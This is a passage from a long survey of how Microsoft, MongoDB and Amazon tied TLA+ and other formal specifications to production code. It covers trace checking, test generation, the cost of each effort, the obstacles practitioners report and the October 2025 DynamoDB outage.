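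TLC produced the failure in four steps: the dispatcher begins the write, a majority of servers receives it, the dispatcher puts the key in the queue, and the worker reads "not found". When the modellers sent the token through the queue along with the key, a far smaller change than a redesign, TLC found no failure. The published accounts don't record whether the service adopted this change.

Modelling the incident took about one person-day, because the database model already existed. The owner of the original incident report was pleased with the demonstration but not surprised by the cause, which engineers had suspected but couldn't reproduce. The model was mainly useful for confirming their suspicion and trying out a repair.

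### Checking the code of the Confidential Consortium Framework

The Cosmos DB model isn't connected to the database's code, which Hackett and colleagues considered too large and complex for such a connection to be practical. They admit that only a human reviewer could find a remaining error in the model. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how another Microsoft team connected its models to the code of CCF, open-source software that lets customers run applications on cloud machines without having to trust the machines' operators. Microsoft uses CCF for Azure Confidential Ledger, which keeps tamper-proof records.

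CCF's servers must agree on the order of transactions. Their protocol began as Raft, a widely used algorithm for this purpose, but the developers had changed it so much that nobody had proved the result correct. The team could adapt an existing TLA+ specification of Raft. CCF had 63,000 lines of C++ and a new release about every 11 days, so the team wanted checks that would keep working as the code changed.

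They wrote one model of how the servers reach agreement and another of what clients can observe. They then used trace checking to compare each model with the code. For the agreement protocol, the method works as follows:

1. The existing tests run the real code for several servers under a single clock and can delay or lose messages.
2. At 15 points in the code, the program records what a server has just done, such as sending a batch of log entries, along with a few values.
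3. A second TLA+ specification reads this record one line at a time. It permits a step only if the main specification allows that step and the step matches the line.
4. TLC looks for at least one complete sequence of steps that fits the whole record. If there is none, the code and the specification disagree, or the logging is wrong.

A record and a model rarely divide the work into the same steps. For example, CCF's servers update their election number and process a message in one step, but the specification had two steps for this, so the team let TLC combine them. The record also doesn't show lost messages, so the team let TLC drop messages before any step. Howard and colleagues think MongoDB's engineers had difficulty with trace checking partly because they didn't use these techniques.

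TLC originally tried all explanations of a record in parallel. The team changed it to follow one explanation as far as possible before trying another, since one is enough. For the client model, this cut the time to check one record from about an hour to less than a second. When a check fails, TLC can't print a sequence that leads to an error, as it can in ordinary model checking. Engineers have to look at where the longest partial match stopped and work out which side is wrong.

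### Six bugs in the agreement protocol

The work revealed six serious bugs in the agreement protocol, and the team fixed all of them before they affected a customer:

| Mistake in the code | How the team found it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Counted votes from the old and new groups of servers together | Exhaustive model checking | Two leaders at once |
| Left out one of Raft's checks before committing older entries | Comparing the specification with the code by hand | Loss of committed entries |
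| Let a refusal from another server change the leader's record of progress | Trace checking, then random simulation of the model | Entries committed too early |
| Deleted entries after an out-of-date message | Trace checking | Loss of committed entries |
| Confirmed entries that might conflict with the leader's | Trace checking, while fixing the previous bug | Leader counts copies that don't exist |
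| Let a retiring server stop responding too soon | Simulation, after making the model more realistic | The whole network stops for good |

The first bug affected leader elections while servers were being replaced. If operators replace servers 1, 2 and 3 with servers 3, 4 and 5, a new leader needs at least two votes from each group until the change is complete. The faulty code required only any three votes from the five servers, so servers 3, 4 and 5 could elect a leader although only one of them belonged to the old group. Servers 1 and 2 could elect another if they hadn't yet received the change. TLC took 48 hours on a 128-core machine to find the bug. The bug had caused no trouble in production because the operators only added or removed one server at a time.

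The second bug shows the limits of ordinary tests. The developers' fix passed every test, including a new one written for the purpose. Months later, trace checking required the team to describe that part of the code more accurately in the specification, and simulation then showed that the fix was itself unsafe. Similarly, TLC rejected a repair that Munteanu's team at Amazon had already reviewed.

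The existing tests had already triggered the fourth bug, but nobody had noticed because the tests checked for errors only at certain points. Trace checking compares every recorded step with the specification. It needs no new tests, but it can examine only behavior that the tests trigger. The production version of CCF doesn't record these steps.

The client model exposed a misunderstanding, not a programming error. In four seconds, TLC found a 12-step case in which a client reads old data from a leader that has not yet detected that another server has replaced it. As with Cosmos DB, someone had to decide what users should be able to rely on. The team decided that this rare behaviour was acceptable for most applications and planned to explain it more clearly to developers.

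### From a specialist's project to a routine test

The two CCF models needed very different amounts of work:

| | Agreement between servers | What clients observe |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 1,134 | 375 |
| Additional lines for trace checking | 369 | 111 |
| Effort to add trace checking | About two engineer-months over four months | About one engineer-week over two weeks |

The effort figures don't include writing the original specifications. For the agreement protocol, writing the extra lines was a minor task, and adding the new logging took about a day. Most of the two months went on extending TLC, deciding whether each mismatch was a fault in the code or the specification, and finding ways to match steps of different sizes.

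Before trace checking began in spring 2023, the team was not confident that the specification matched the code. Different people had written them, with different ideas of how the protocol worked. The team corrected some errors that existed only in the specification, and the code contained bugs that could not be found by checking the specification.

The team now runs simulation and trace checking as part of the automatic tests on changes to CCF. Exhaustive model checking is usually too slow for this, so TLC explores random behaviour for a fixed time instead. Once the team trusted the specification, it also began to design new features there first, such as a message that a departing leader uses to nominate its successor.

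CCF's engineers did almost all the trace checking for the client model, with little help from the TLA+ specialist. By then the specialist had extended TLC, and the engineers had attended TLA+ workshops and practised on the harder model. ShardStore's engineers similarly took over their checks after specialists had built the tools and the first examples. But all five people who wrote the CCF paper worked at Azure Research, one of them jointly with a university, so the team may have been more comfortable with formal methods than an ordinary product team.

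### Models for users and models for developers

The Cosmos DB model and CCF's client model are nearly the same length and are used to answer the same kind of question, but only CCF's can reveal when the code stops matching it. If Cosmos DB's developers change what a read may return, no failing test will show that the model is out of date, so somebody has to remember to update it. The Cosmos DB model is still useful to many teams, because any team whose service stores data in Cosmos DB can include it in their own model. Microsoft's official documentation links to it.

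CCF's experience suggests that Microsoft could check at least part of the Cosmos DB model. CCF's engineers tested their client model by sending requests through the product's public interface and recording the answers, without changing its code. This should also be possible with a much larger database. The hard part would be provoking the rare failures and delays in which Cosmos DB behaves unexpectedly, because testing only ordinary requests would reveal little about those cases.

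Both projects depended heavily on Kuppe, who co-wrote both papers, taught the class and had led the development of TLC for more than a decade. *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* (2023), a post on Demirbas's blog about the article of the same name, says that most intermediate and advanced TLA+ users have probably had help from him. Rowe was just as necessary to the Cosmos DB model, but his role was to explain the product and review drafts. Neither project shows what a Microsoft team could have done without a TLA+ specialist like Kuppe, although the earlier Azure accounts suggest that some engineers managed well enough on smaller problems.

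There is little public evidence of later use. In 2024 Howard and colleagues described CCF's specifications as actively maintained, and Kuppe, still at Microsoft, gave a talk at TLA+ Conf (2024) about checking system executions. An independent foundation is now responsible for the language. Microsoft's *TLA+ Foundation aims to bring math-based software modeling to the mainstream* reported at the time that Lamport, then 82, was nearing retirement. The foundation maintains its own version of Lamport's list of industrial uses and has added entries for MongoDB, Oracle and Google, but the Microsoft entry still repeats his text from 2019. Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, found that little is still known about how companies use the language. The Azure Storage engineer who wrote her first production specification with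 AI help in 2025 shows that new people at Microsoft were still starting to use TLA+, but nobody has published a count of them.

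## MongoDB's attempts to tie TLA+ models to code

Two MongoDB engineers tried trace checking on the company's database server in 2020, about three years before the CCF team began using it, and gave up after ten weeks of work. A colleague had more success with another product, where he generated tests from a TLA+ model and found a bug that extensive random testing had missed. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes both projects in detail.

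The title refers to a method that academics had tried on a small example application. Engineers write several small models, each covering one aspect of a system, just before they write the code. They then update models and code together and keep comparing them, either by trace checking, which finds program behaviour that the model forbids, or by test generation. The generated tests are based on the model's behaviours and find where the program fails to do what the model requires.

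MongoDB hoped to use the method on future projects, but both trials began with existing code.

### Recording the database server

MongoDB keeps copies of the data on several machines, usually three. One machine, the leader, accepts writes and adds them to a log, which the others copy. A write is committed once a majority of the machines have it. Engineers had already written RaftMongo, a TLA+ model of how the machines learn which writes are committed.

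Jesse Davis and Judah Schvimer planned to record all 423 handwritten replication tests and 23 sets of randomised tests, and check the recordings against all of the company's server models. They started with RaftMongo, which describes each machine by its role, its log, and the values it stores for the latest election and the latest committed write. They added code that recorded these four values after every step. A Python script merged the machines' records by time and reconstructed the state of the whole group, and TLC checked whether RaftMongo allowed that sequence of states.

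The hardest part was recording the values at the right moment. When the leader accepts a write, it has to record the write before any other machine can copy it, or the copy may appear to come first. The recording code therefore had to take several locks. The server's threads must always take these locks in the same order to avoid deadlock. Suppose the order is A, B, C, and the code that makes a machine the leader already holds A and C. Reading the log also requires B. Taking B while holding C could deadlock the server, but releasing C first could let other machines learn of the new leader too early.

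Davis and Schvimer spent about a month on this problem and eventually found that RaftMongo would accept a slightly out-of-date copy of the log wherever they couldn't lock it. Amazon's PObserve avoids this problem because it checks properties of logged events and doesn't need a snapshot of each machine's state.

### A model at the wrong level of detail

RaftMongo's authors had written it to explain and check a design, so they had left out or idealised much of what the server did. Trace checking exposed these differences immediately:

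| RaftMongo's assumption | The server's behaviour | The engineers' response |
|---|---|---|
| There is never more than one leader | An old and a new leader can briefly coexist | Avoided tests in which this happened |
| All machines learn of an election at once | They learn of it at different times | Changed the model |
| A new machine copies the whole log | It copies only recent entries | Had the script fill in the missing entries |
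| A machine that is still copying data doesn't count towards a majority | It does count | Finished the copying before the test began writing |

The last row describes a real bug, which MongoDB already knew about and planned to fix in a later release. It stopped the check four steps into a recording of nearly 2,700 events, and the rest went unchecked until the engineers worked around it. They also worried that a mistake in the script that filled in missing log entries could hide a bug in the server.

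To make the model more realistic, the engineers added or changed 252 of its 345 lines, which took three weeks. These changes increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the time TLC needed to check the model from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. More detail would have slowed checking further.

The MongoDB team checked five handwritten tests and one randomised test, and only one of the handwritten tests passed. They stopped because the next model would have taken nearly as much work as RaftMongo. The new model described the server's locks and shared no variables with RaftMongo, so they could have reused little of their recording code or their script.

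### Merging two edits to a list

Max Hirschhorn worked on Realm Sync, which let mobile apps edit data offline and merged the changes later. The phones and the central server had shared one C++ program for merging, but MongoDB was rewriting the server's version in Go. The C++ and Go programs had to resolve every conflict identically.

Suppose two phones start with the list 1, 2, 3. One replaces the third element with 4 while the other deletes the second. Positions count from 0:

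| | Phone A | Phone B |
|---|---|---|
| Own edit | Set position 2 to 4 | Delete position 1 |
| List after own edit | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Edit received from the other phone | Delete position 1 | Set position 2 to 4 |
| Edit after adjustment | Delete position 1 | Set position 1 to 4 |
| Final list | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

Phone B can't apply A's edit as it stands, because its list no longer has a position 2. The merge rule therefore moves the edit one place to the left. In TLA+, with shorter names than the original, the rule is:

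```
MergeDeleteSet(del, set) ==
  CASE set.ndx = del.ndx -> Pair(<<del>>, <<>>)
    [] set.ndx > del.ndx -> Pair(<<del>>, <<[set EXCEPT !.ndx = @ - 1]>>)
    [] OTHER             -> Pair(<<del>>, <<set>>)
```

Each pair lists what phone A should apply, then what phone B should apply. If both edits affect the same element, the deletion takes precedence and B applies nothing. If the replaced element comes after the deleted one, its position (`ndx`) falls by one. Otherwise neither edit changes.

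Realm Sync had 19 kinds of edit and needed 190 merge rules, most of them trivial. Hirschhorn modelled the 21 rules for lists, which were the most complicated and took up about 1,000 lines of C++. He pasted the C++ into a TLA+ file and rewrote it by hand, which took about 40 hours over two weeks. TLC repeatedly caught his copying mistakes, because they left the phones with different lists.

TLC also crashed when one phone swapped two elements and another moved one, because the rule for that case never finished running. The C++ code had the same fault. MongoDB left the swap operation out of the Go server and began phasing it out of the C++ version.

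### 4,913 generated tests

Hirschhorn then had TLC list every way in which three phones could each make one edit to a list of three elements. A program he wrote in Go turned each of the 4,913 results into a C++ test. The number is 17 × 17 × 17, apparently because each phone has 17 possible edits: three replacements, four insertions, six moves, three deletions and clearing the list. The generated tests reached far more of the merge code than the handwritten ones:

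| Tests | Branches reached, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 (21%) |
| About 8 million random runs | 79 (92%) |
| 4,913 generated tests | 86 (100%) |

All the generated tests passed. The model and the test generator took one engineer a month.

These results show that the C++ code and the model agree, but Hirschhorn had copied the model from that code, so a badly chosen rule would appear in both. TLC checked only that everyone ended up with the same list, and rules that always emptied the list would have passed. The tests were therefore most useful for the new Go program. Davis and colleagues say that the two programs' list rules always agree, but they publish detailed results only for C++. MongoDB has since discontinued the product.

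### Modelling transactions after their release

MongoDB's later models came from its research group. William Schultz and Murat Demirbas modelled distributed transactions, which group reads and writes on several machines so that either all take effect or none do. MongoDB's *Formal Methods Beyond Correctness* (2026) dates the feature to 2019, several years before they modelled it.

*Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB* (Schultz and Demirbas, 2025) splits the model in two. One part (571 lines) describes how machines coordinate a transaction, and the other (332 lines) describes the behavior they rely on from WiredTiger, the storage engine on each machine. According to *Modular verification of MongoDB Transactions using TLA+* (Demirbas, 2025), Schultz proposed the separate storage model and wrote the program that generates tests from it.

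Comparing this model with WiredTiger exposed a mistake in an early version. Each transaction reads the database as it stood at a chosen time, and its own writes take effect at a time chosen when it commits. These times are counters, which different machines choose separately, so events can happen in this order:

1. Transaction 1 writes a new value and prepares to commit at time 1 or later.
2. Transaction 2 starts, and will read the database as it stood at time 3.
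3. Transaction 1 commits at time 2.
4. Transaction 2 reads the value.

Transaction 2 should get the new value, because time 2 is before time 3. The early model gave each transaction a fixed copy of the data when it started, so it predicted the old value. Schultz and Demirbas corrected the model.

The final model, with two transactions, two keys and three possible times, produced 87,143 tests, compared with the few thousand that MongoDB's engineers had written by hand. Generating and running them took about 43 minutes, and WiredTiger passed them all. The tests make one call at a time, so they don't cover overlapping calls. MongoDB hopes to model more of WiredTiger and to sample tests at random, according to its paper *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026).

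The researchers also used the model to check whether MongoDB is stricter than necessary. The protocol permits about 76% of the transaction histories allowed by one of MongoDB's weaker guarantees. The figure would be 79% if reads no longer waited for transactions that are about to commit. Removing that wait might make the database faster, but the researchers don't report that MongoDB has done so.

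### Trace checking works on the storage engine

MongoDB also sponsored research on trace checking by Finn Hackett, the doctoral student who had modelled Cosmos DB, and Davis mentored him. In *OmniLink*, Hackett, Wrench and colleagues (2026) applied trace checking to WiredTiger. They used Schultz and Demirbas's storage model and changed only two lines of it.

OmniLink avoids the locking problem that had held up Davis and Schvimer. It records when each call to WiredTiger starts and ends and what the call returns, but not the engine's internal state. TLC then looks for an order of calls that fits the recorded times and is allowed by the model.

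Connecting the model took one person-day. Writing a program to make random calls took another week and a half, mostly because WiredTiger shuts down when it receives certain invalid calls. The model also kept every past transaction, which made long recordings too slow to check, and fixing that took four more days. In total, the work took about two and a half weeks, excluding time spent building OmniLink.

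The paper's introduction mentions new bugs in WiredTiger, but its detailed results list only two errors, both in the model. The model rejected some equal timestamps that WiredTiger accepts, and it allowed transactions to commit only in timestamp order, which WiredTiger doesn't always follow. Generated tests can easily miss errors like these, where the model is stricter than the code, because they try only what the model allows. WiredTiger's passing all 87,143 tests therefore did not show that the model was complete.

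### Whether the specification has to come first

In his 2025 retrospective, *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis partly blames the 2020 failure on timing. Engineers had written the RaftMongo model long after most of the server. He thinks that if they had written it first, with trace checking in mind, the model and the code would have had similar structures and been much easier to compare.

Hirschhorn's success doesn't support that explanation, because his model also came after the C++ code. The 2020 paper emphasises how closely a model follows the code, and Hirschhorn's followed it line by line. But two projects can't establish this either, since they differed in almost every other respect. The merge rules were self-contained code that always gave the same result for the same edits, while the server had hundreds of thousands of lines of code, many threads and elections that could happen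 at any time. Nobody tried trace checking on the merge rules, and the engineers ruled out test generation for the server because they couldn't easily make it follow a given sequence of steps.

Later projects are better evidence that a specification doesn't have to be written before the code. WiredTiger and Microsoft's CCF both existed before anyone compared them with a model, and both comparisons worked. The WiredTiger model describes calls that a test can make and observe from outside. CCF's engineers spent months making their model and code agree. Davis now recommends modelling events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, and fixing each mismatch as soon as it appears.

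Anyone who writes the model after the code still has to find out what the code does, and then decide for each mismatch whether the code or the model is wrong. MongoDB resolved all the published mismatches between WiredTiger and its model by changing the model. The revised model gave MongoDB a precise description of an interface that its developers had often misunderstood, but it came too late to improve the original design.

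AI may reduce the cost of modelling existing code. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote the models, added the recording code and checked the traces without human help. Their checks of MongoDB took 157 minutes and cost $47.54 on average. The agents found 15 new bugs and reproduced them in the running code, but MongoDB's developers had not confirmed any when the paper appeared.

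MongoDB is also encouraging its engineers to write models earlier. After its first two-day TLA+ workshop, only one or two people went on to model anything. Demirbas (2026) reports in *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* that almost everyone at the second workshop, in May 2026, started a model, usually of a project they were working on. They had less than two hours of teaching, an AI assistant to write the TLA+, and Davis, Schultz and Demirbas to help them. One attendee said that modelling gave them confidence in a design they would otherwise have had to build to test. Demirbas doesn't say whether any attendees have since compared their models with code.

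## Who wrote the specifications, what it cost and what the checks missed

Few firms report what happened to a specification after its first success. The table below compares the main cases, and a dash means nobody has published the information. The table omits learning time because only Amazon's early TLA+ users reported it, and they took two to three weeks.

| Case | First authors | Later upkeep | Effort | Lines of specification; lines of code | Link to the code | Bugs found |
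|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, early TLA+ models | Product engineers | DynamoDB's engineers for one model; others – | About 2 weeks for some models | 102 to 939 per model; – | None | 10, in designs |
| Windows USB driver, P | Driver developers | – | – | One text for both | Generated C | Over 300 |
| S3 consistency, P | "The S3 team" | – | More than the implementation, for all methods together | – | Checks of runnable code | Several |
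| ShardStore | 3 specialists | Product engineers | 21 person-months | 450, or 8,872 with checks; 44,048 | Random tests | 16 |
| S3 interface model | Mixed team | Service engineers (expected) | – | – | Generated tests | 372 |
| IAM engine | Team with many specialists | – | 4 years for the whole project | 11,570 with proofs; 2,751 | Proof | 20, all in the specification |
| Cedar | Specialists | Mostly specialists | 6 months for the Lean version; staff – | 1,673 without proofs; 15,693 | Random tests | 14 with the model, 11 without |
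| AWS C Common | 1 specialist, 2 interns | Partly developers | 24 weeks | 4,900; – | Proof up to a size limit | 83 |
| Rust standard library | Amazon staff and outsiders | Mainly Amazon staff | – | 725 handwritten harnesses; about 34,000 functions | Proof, mostly up to a size limit | No new memory-safety vulnerabilities |
| s2n | Galois, a contractor | – | 3 months for HMAC, 8 for the handshake | 3 for HMAC; 103 | Proof for chosen sizes | Missing handshake branches |
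| Hyper-V parsers | – | – | – | 5,026; 23,450 | Generated C | – |
| Cosmos DB | Intern and specialist | – | 2 person-months | 390; – | None | 1 documentation error |
| CCF | Research team with a specialist | The same team | Over 2 engineer-months for the link alone | 1,509; 63,000 | Trace checking | 6 |
| MongoDB server | Company engineers | Gave up the comparison | 10 weeks for the attempted link | 345; hundreds of thousands | Trace checking | 1, already known |
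| Realm Sync | 1 engineer | Product discontinued | 1 month | –; about 1,000 | Generated tests | 1 |

The effort a specification took depended largely on how closely the team tied it to the code. Amazon's engineers could write a TLA+ model in a couple of weeks because they checked only the design. ShardStore's reference models are 1% as long as the product, and CCF's are about 2%, but both teams spent months on the tests and logging that compare them with the code. For IAM's engine, which the team proved correct, the specification and proofs were four times as long as the implementation. The comparison is rough, because the systems also differ in size and risk. None of these accounts gives the hours spent on upkeep.

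### Who knew the system and who knew the notation

Amazon's first TLA+ users and Max Hirschhorn at MongoDB were product engineers who wrote their models largely alone. They knew their systems well and had a pressing problem to solve. Starting this way takes the fewest resources, but it relies on one person's enthusiasm.

AWS relied on specialist teams for the proofs of IAM and Cedar, as Apple did for its cryptographic library. Both firms wanted to prove much more than memory safety, and no published account describes product engineers writing such proofs without help.

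On ShardStore and AWS C Common, specialists built the tools and the first examples, then passed part of the work to product engineers. CCF's engineers took over in a similar way when they connected their second model to the code. ShardStore has the best record of upkeep, since its engineers made almost all the later changes to the reference models.

Amazon also used Galois for s2n, and university teams and others for the Rust standard library. These outsiders could start from published standards or documented safety conditions, so they had less to learn from Amazon's staff.

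Several cases fit none of these arrangements. The Windows USB developers wrote state machines that were also the program, so they had no separate specification to hand over. For Cosmos DB, a product engineer corrected drafts by an intern and a TLA+ specialist. For S3's consistency change and the Hyper-V parsers, the published accounts don't name the individuals who wrote the specifications.

Wherever the authors are known, they either knew the system or could learn about it from a source such as a standard, existing code or a colleague on the product team. Firms could hire people who knew the notation or give their own engineers time to learn it, but they had no such substitute for people who knew what the system was supposed to do.

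### What practitioners and experts call the main obstacles

Surveys cover people whose projects never led to a paper. For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) collected 216 responses between August 2017 and March 2019. They recruited people through online groups, mailing lists and their own contacts, and estimate that 1% to 2% of those they reached replied. Half the respondents had used formal methods as engineers or consultants, and 72% had used them in academic work.

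Overall, the respondents found formal methods useful but hard to use. They rated scaling up to large systems the hardest of seven obstacles, followed by a lack of skills and education. People who had used the methods in practice worried more about scale, while those who hadn't, many of them students, worried more about skills. Those who planned to use formal methods less in future ranked poor tools as the top obstacle.

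Respondents rated maintenance the least difficult of the seven, which conflicts with industrial cases such as IAM's engine, where broken proofs delayed releases. Many of them may never have maintained a specification over several years, since much of their experience was academic.

For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol invited 170 experts, of whom 130 replied. Each could choose up to 12 factors that limit wider use in industry. The main answers on skills, tools, management and cost were:

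| Limiting factor | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods don't fit into the industrial design cycle | 66.9% |
| The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers are not aware of formal methods | 57.7% |
| The methods cost too much, with no perceived immediate benefit | 26.9% |
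| Professional tools are too expensive | 14.6% |

The organisers began their list with the chairs and invited speakers of a formal methods conference, so the figures mostly reflect what leading specialists believe about other people. That may explain why so few chose cost. A manager who had to give up two engineers for nine months, as ShardStore's specialists needed, might rank it higher. Most of the experts expected a return, but 58.5% expected it in the medium and long term and only 15.4% immediately.

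The experts disagreed about who would use formal methods in future. 42.3% said a large number of mainstream engineers, and 43.8% said a small number of skilled experts. Several commented that both would happen, with many engineers using the tools lightly and routinely and a few experts using them heavily. Amazon already works roughly this way. Its developers write memory-safety harnesses, and its specialists prove theorems about Cedar.

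When asked where formal methods help most, 77.7% of the experts chose generating test cases and 45.4% chose certifying that the final code is correct. MongoDB's experience with Realm Sync supports the first answer, because the generated tests reached every branch of the merge code.

More recent work names similar obstacles. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on a qualitative survey in industry and academia, identifies a lack of expertise, tools that are hard to use and slow performance. The people surveyed wanted to verify pieces of code in isolation, see counterexamples they could easily understand and get help when a proof fails. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) describes a search for tools that engineers could add to an existing project. It reports that the documentation is often incomplete or inconsistent,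 and that different tools use different terms, which makes their results hard to compare.

### How often people misread a formal statement

Engineers may write a specification that differs from what they meant, and training is usually measured only by whether they produce one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied this problem in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), after two of them attended a research talk where the speaker explained a temporal logic incorrectly. Nobody in the audience noticed, although many knew something about the subject.

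The logic was linear temporal logic, which has the "always" and "eventually" of TLA+ and also "until". Greenman and colleagues first had 90 students write and answer questions, to discover which ones caused trouble. They then gave the most revealing questions to three other groups, who translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

| Group | People | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
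|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out `always`. For example, the requirement that a blue light is on whenever a red light is on should be written `always (Red => Blue)`. Without `always`, the formula applies only to the starting state, so a checker would accept a panel on which the red light later comes on alone.

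When reading formulas, many people misunderstood "until". The formula `Red until Blue` requires the blue light to come on at some point, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven students in 2022 thought the formula allowed the light to never come on.

These error rates may overstate how often engineers make such mistakes in everyday work. The students could check only whether a formula was grammatical, whereas an engineer can run a model checker and see a surprising trace. Some of the English sentences were ambiguous, and each researcher answered only two writing questions. Engineers who check only invariants, as many do, also avoid most of these operators. They can still make logical mistakes, such as the impossible condition that reviewers missed in AWS C Common.

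An experiment on reviewing specifications gave worse results. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, sets of constraints for a player in a simulated game of capture the flag. The constraints were in signal temporal logic, a related notation. Participants judged whether the constraints would keep the player out of harm and let it complete its task, and they were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the constraints, so they did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones.

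This tendency matters because Cedar, ShardStore and the Rust contest all rely partly on human reviewers to catch invalid specifications. The games and short formulas in these studies are very different from a database protocol, and professional reviewers know their product. Even so, the results are a good reason to show reviewers the formula together with concrete behaviour, such as a failing trace or a request that a policy would allow.

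### Bugs in systems with machine-checked proofs

Even a reviewed specification and a valid proof can leave bugs in the finished system. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes: IronFleet from Microsoft Research, and two others called Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it under network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

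| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Interface with unverified software | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely saving the new one |

IronFleet's code did remove duplicate requests, so the gap in its specification caused no wrong results. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider removing duplicates part of the guarantee they were proving. As with Hochstein's lock, the dispute was about what the system should guarantee.

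Two of the tool bugs made each other worse. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The verifier then printed a normal summary followed by a report of the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. The build tool would therefore accept any program, even one that asserted something false.

The interface bugs came from wrong assumptions about networks, disks and memory. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from a network connection would return a whole request, but the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Nine of the eleven interface bugs could make servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no interface bugs.

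Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of looking. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, 12 were in the protocols. They explain that an error in a verified part goes unnoticed only if the specification or the verifier also has an error that happens to hide it.

Their tests target the assumptions around a proof and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool changes the program at random and checks whether verification fails. If the changed program still passes, the specification may have a gap. Finding the gap in IronFleet this way took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which function they changed. Galois used the same idea when it ran its s2n proofs on deliberately broken code.

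Amazon's teams also found some specification errors late in their projects. IAM's team, for example, found seven only when it used real requests. None of the firms in the table describes a verifier that wrongly accepted a program, but most don't say whether they tested for this.

### The October 2025 outage

The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 began in a component that had no formal model, when one automated worker installed an outdated address plan and another deleted it.

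According to AWS, three of these workers, called Enactors, run in separate groups of data centres so that updates can continue if one fails. Craig Howard explained in the talk Kazuya transcribed that they use a lock to take turns. The lock is a record in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, because the engineers couldn't rely on DynamoDB to repair itself.

On the night of the outage, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. The table simplifies what happened, using plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration:

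| Step | Plan in use |
|---|---|
| Enactor 1 checks that plan 110 is newer than the installed plan, then waits for the lock | An earlier plan |
| Enactor 2 installs plan 145 | 145 |
| Enactor 1 gets the lock and installs plan 110 without checking again | 110 |
| Enactor 2 deletes all plans much older than 145 | None |

The lock correctly controlled whose turn it was, but not the order of the plans. A rule against replacing a plan with an older one would have prevented the third step, but it would also have stopped operators from returning to an old plan after a bad update, which the engineers wanted to allow. The better invariant, from *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, is that no Enactor may delete the plan in use.

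A separate fault kept the system from recovering. Each update also had to save the current plan as a rollback point. The deletion left no plan to save, so every later update failed until operators intervened. Demirbas's model reproduces the deletion, but it has no rollback point, so it can't show why the Enactors failed to recover.

Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that every mechanism involved in the incident was added to make the system more reliable: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback point. The failure came from their interaction, so a model of any one of them would have missed it.

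The wider disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, continuing long after DynamoDB's addresses were working again. The service that manages Amazon's physical servers needs DynamoDB to keep a lease on each of them, and during the outage the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the service tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, which created still more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming requests and restarted machines, and had the leases back about three hours after DynamoDB recovered. Customers had trouble starting new servers until the following afternoon.

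Amazon's TLA+ users had said in 2014 that they couldn't predict this kind of overload from a model. DynamoDB's engineers used a new TLA+ model to check their fix for the race condition, and AWS promised new large-scale tests and better limits on incoming work to address the overload.

### Unreported failures and missing comparisons

Nearly every account of these projects comes from people who worked on them and thought them worthwhile. MongoDB's failed attempt at trace checking is the only abandoned effort that a firm has described in detail, and the paper describing it also reported a success. Other firms have probably abandoned projects too, but have little reason to write about them.

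Some successes also stay private. One expert in Garavel and colleagues' survey said that secretive companies don't publicise theirs, and others said that firms often rename a formal methods tool once it succeeds. The published cases could therefore understate how much firms use formal methods and overstate how often a new project succeeds.

The methods can't be ranked by their bug counts, because each team counted different things. Most of the 300 bugs in the Windows USB driver were events that nobody had expected in a particular state. The team rated only two of the 83 issues in AWS C Common as high severity. A single bug in DynamoDB's replication could have lost customers' data.

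A larger problem is that nobody knows what the same people could have found in the same time with other techniques. Jones (2017) raised this objection to Fonseca and colleagues' study of the three verified prototypes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. He argued that researchers should compare which technique produces the most reliable software given equal resources. Fonseca and colleagues declined to compare total bug counts because the unverified systems were much larger, had far more users and had been searched for bugs in a different way.

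Gleirscher and Marmsoler also say that strong evidence for the benefits of formal methods is scarce and largely anecdotal. The best partial comparisons come from projects such as the S3 interface model, which exposed issues that other tests of the same code had missed. These comparisons show that the specifications helped, but not that writing them was the best use of the engineers' time.

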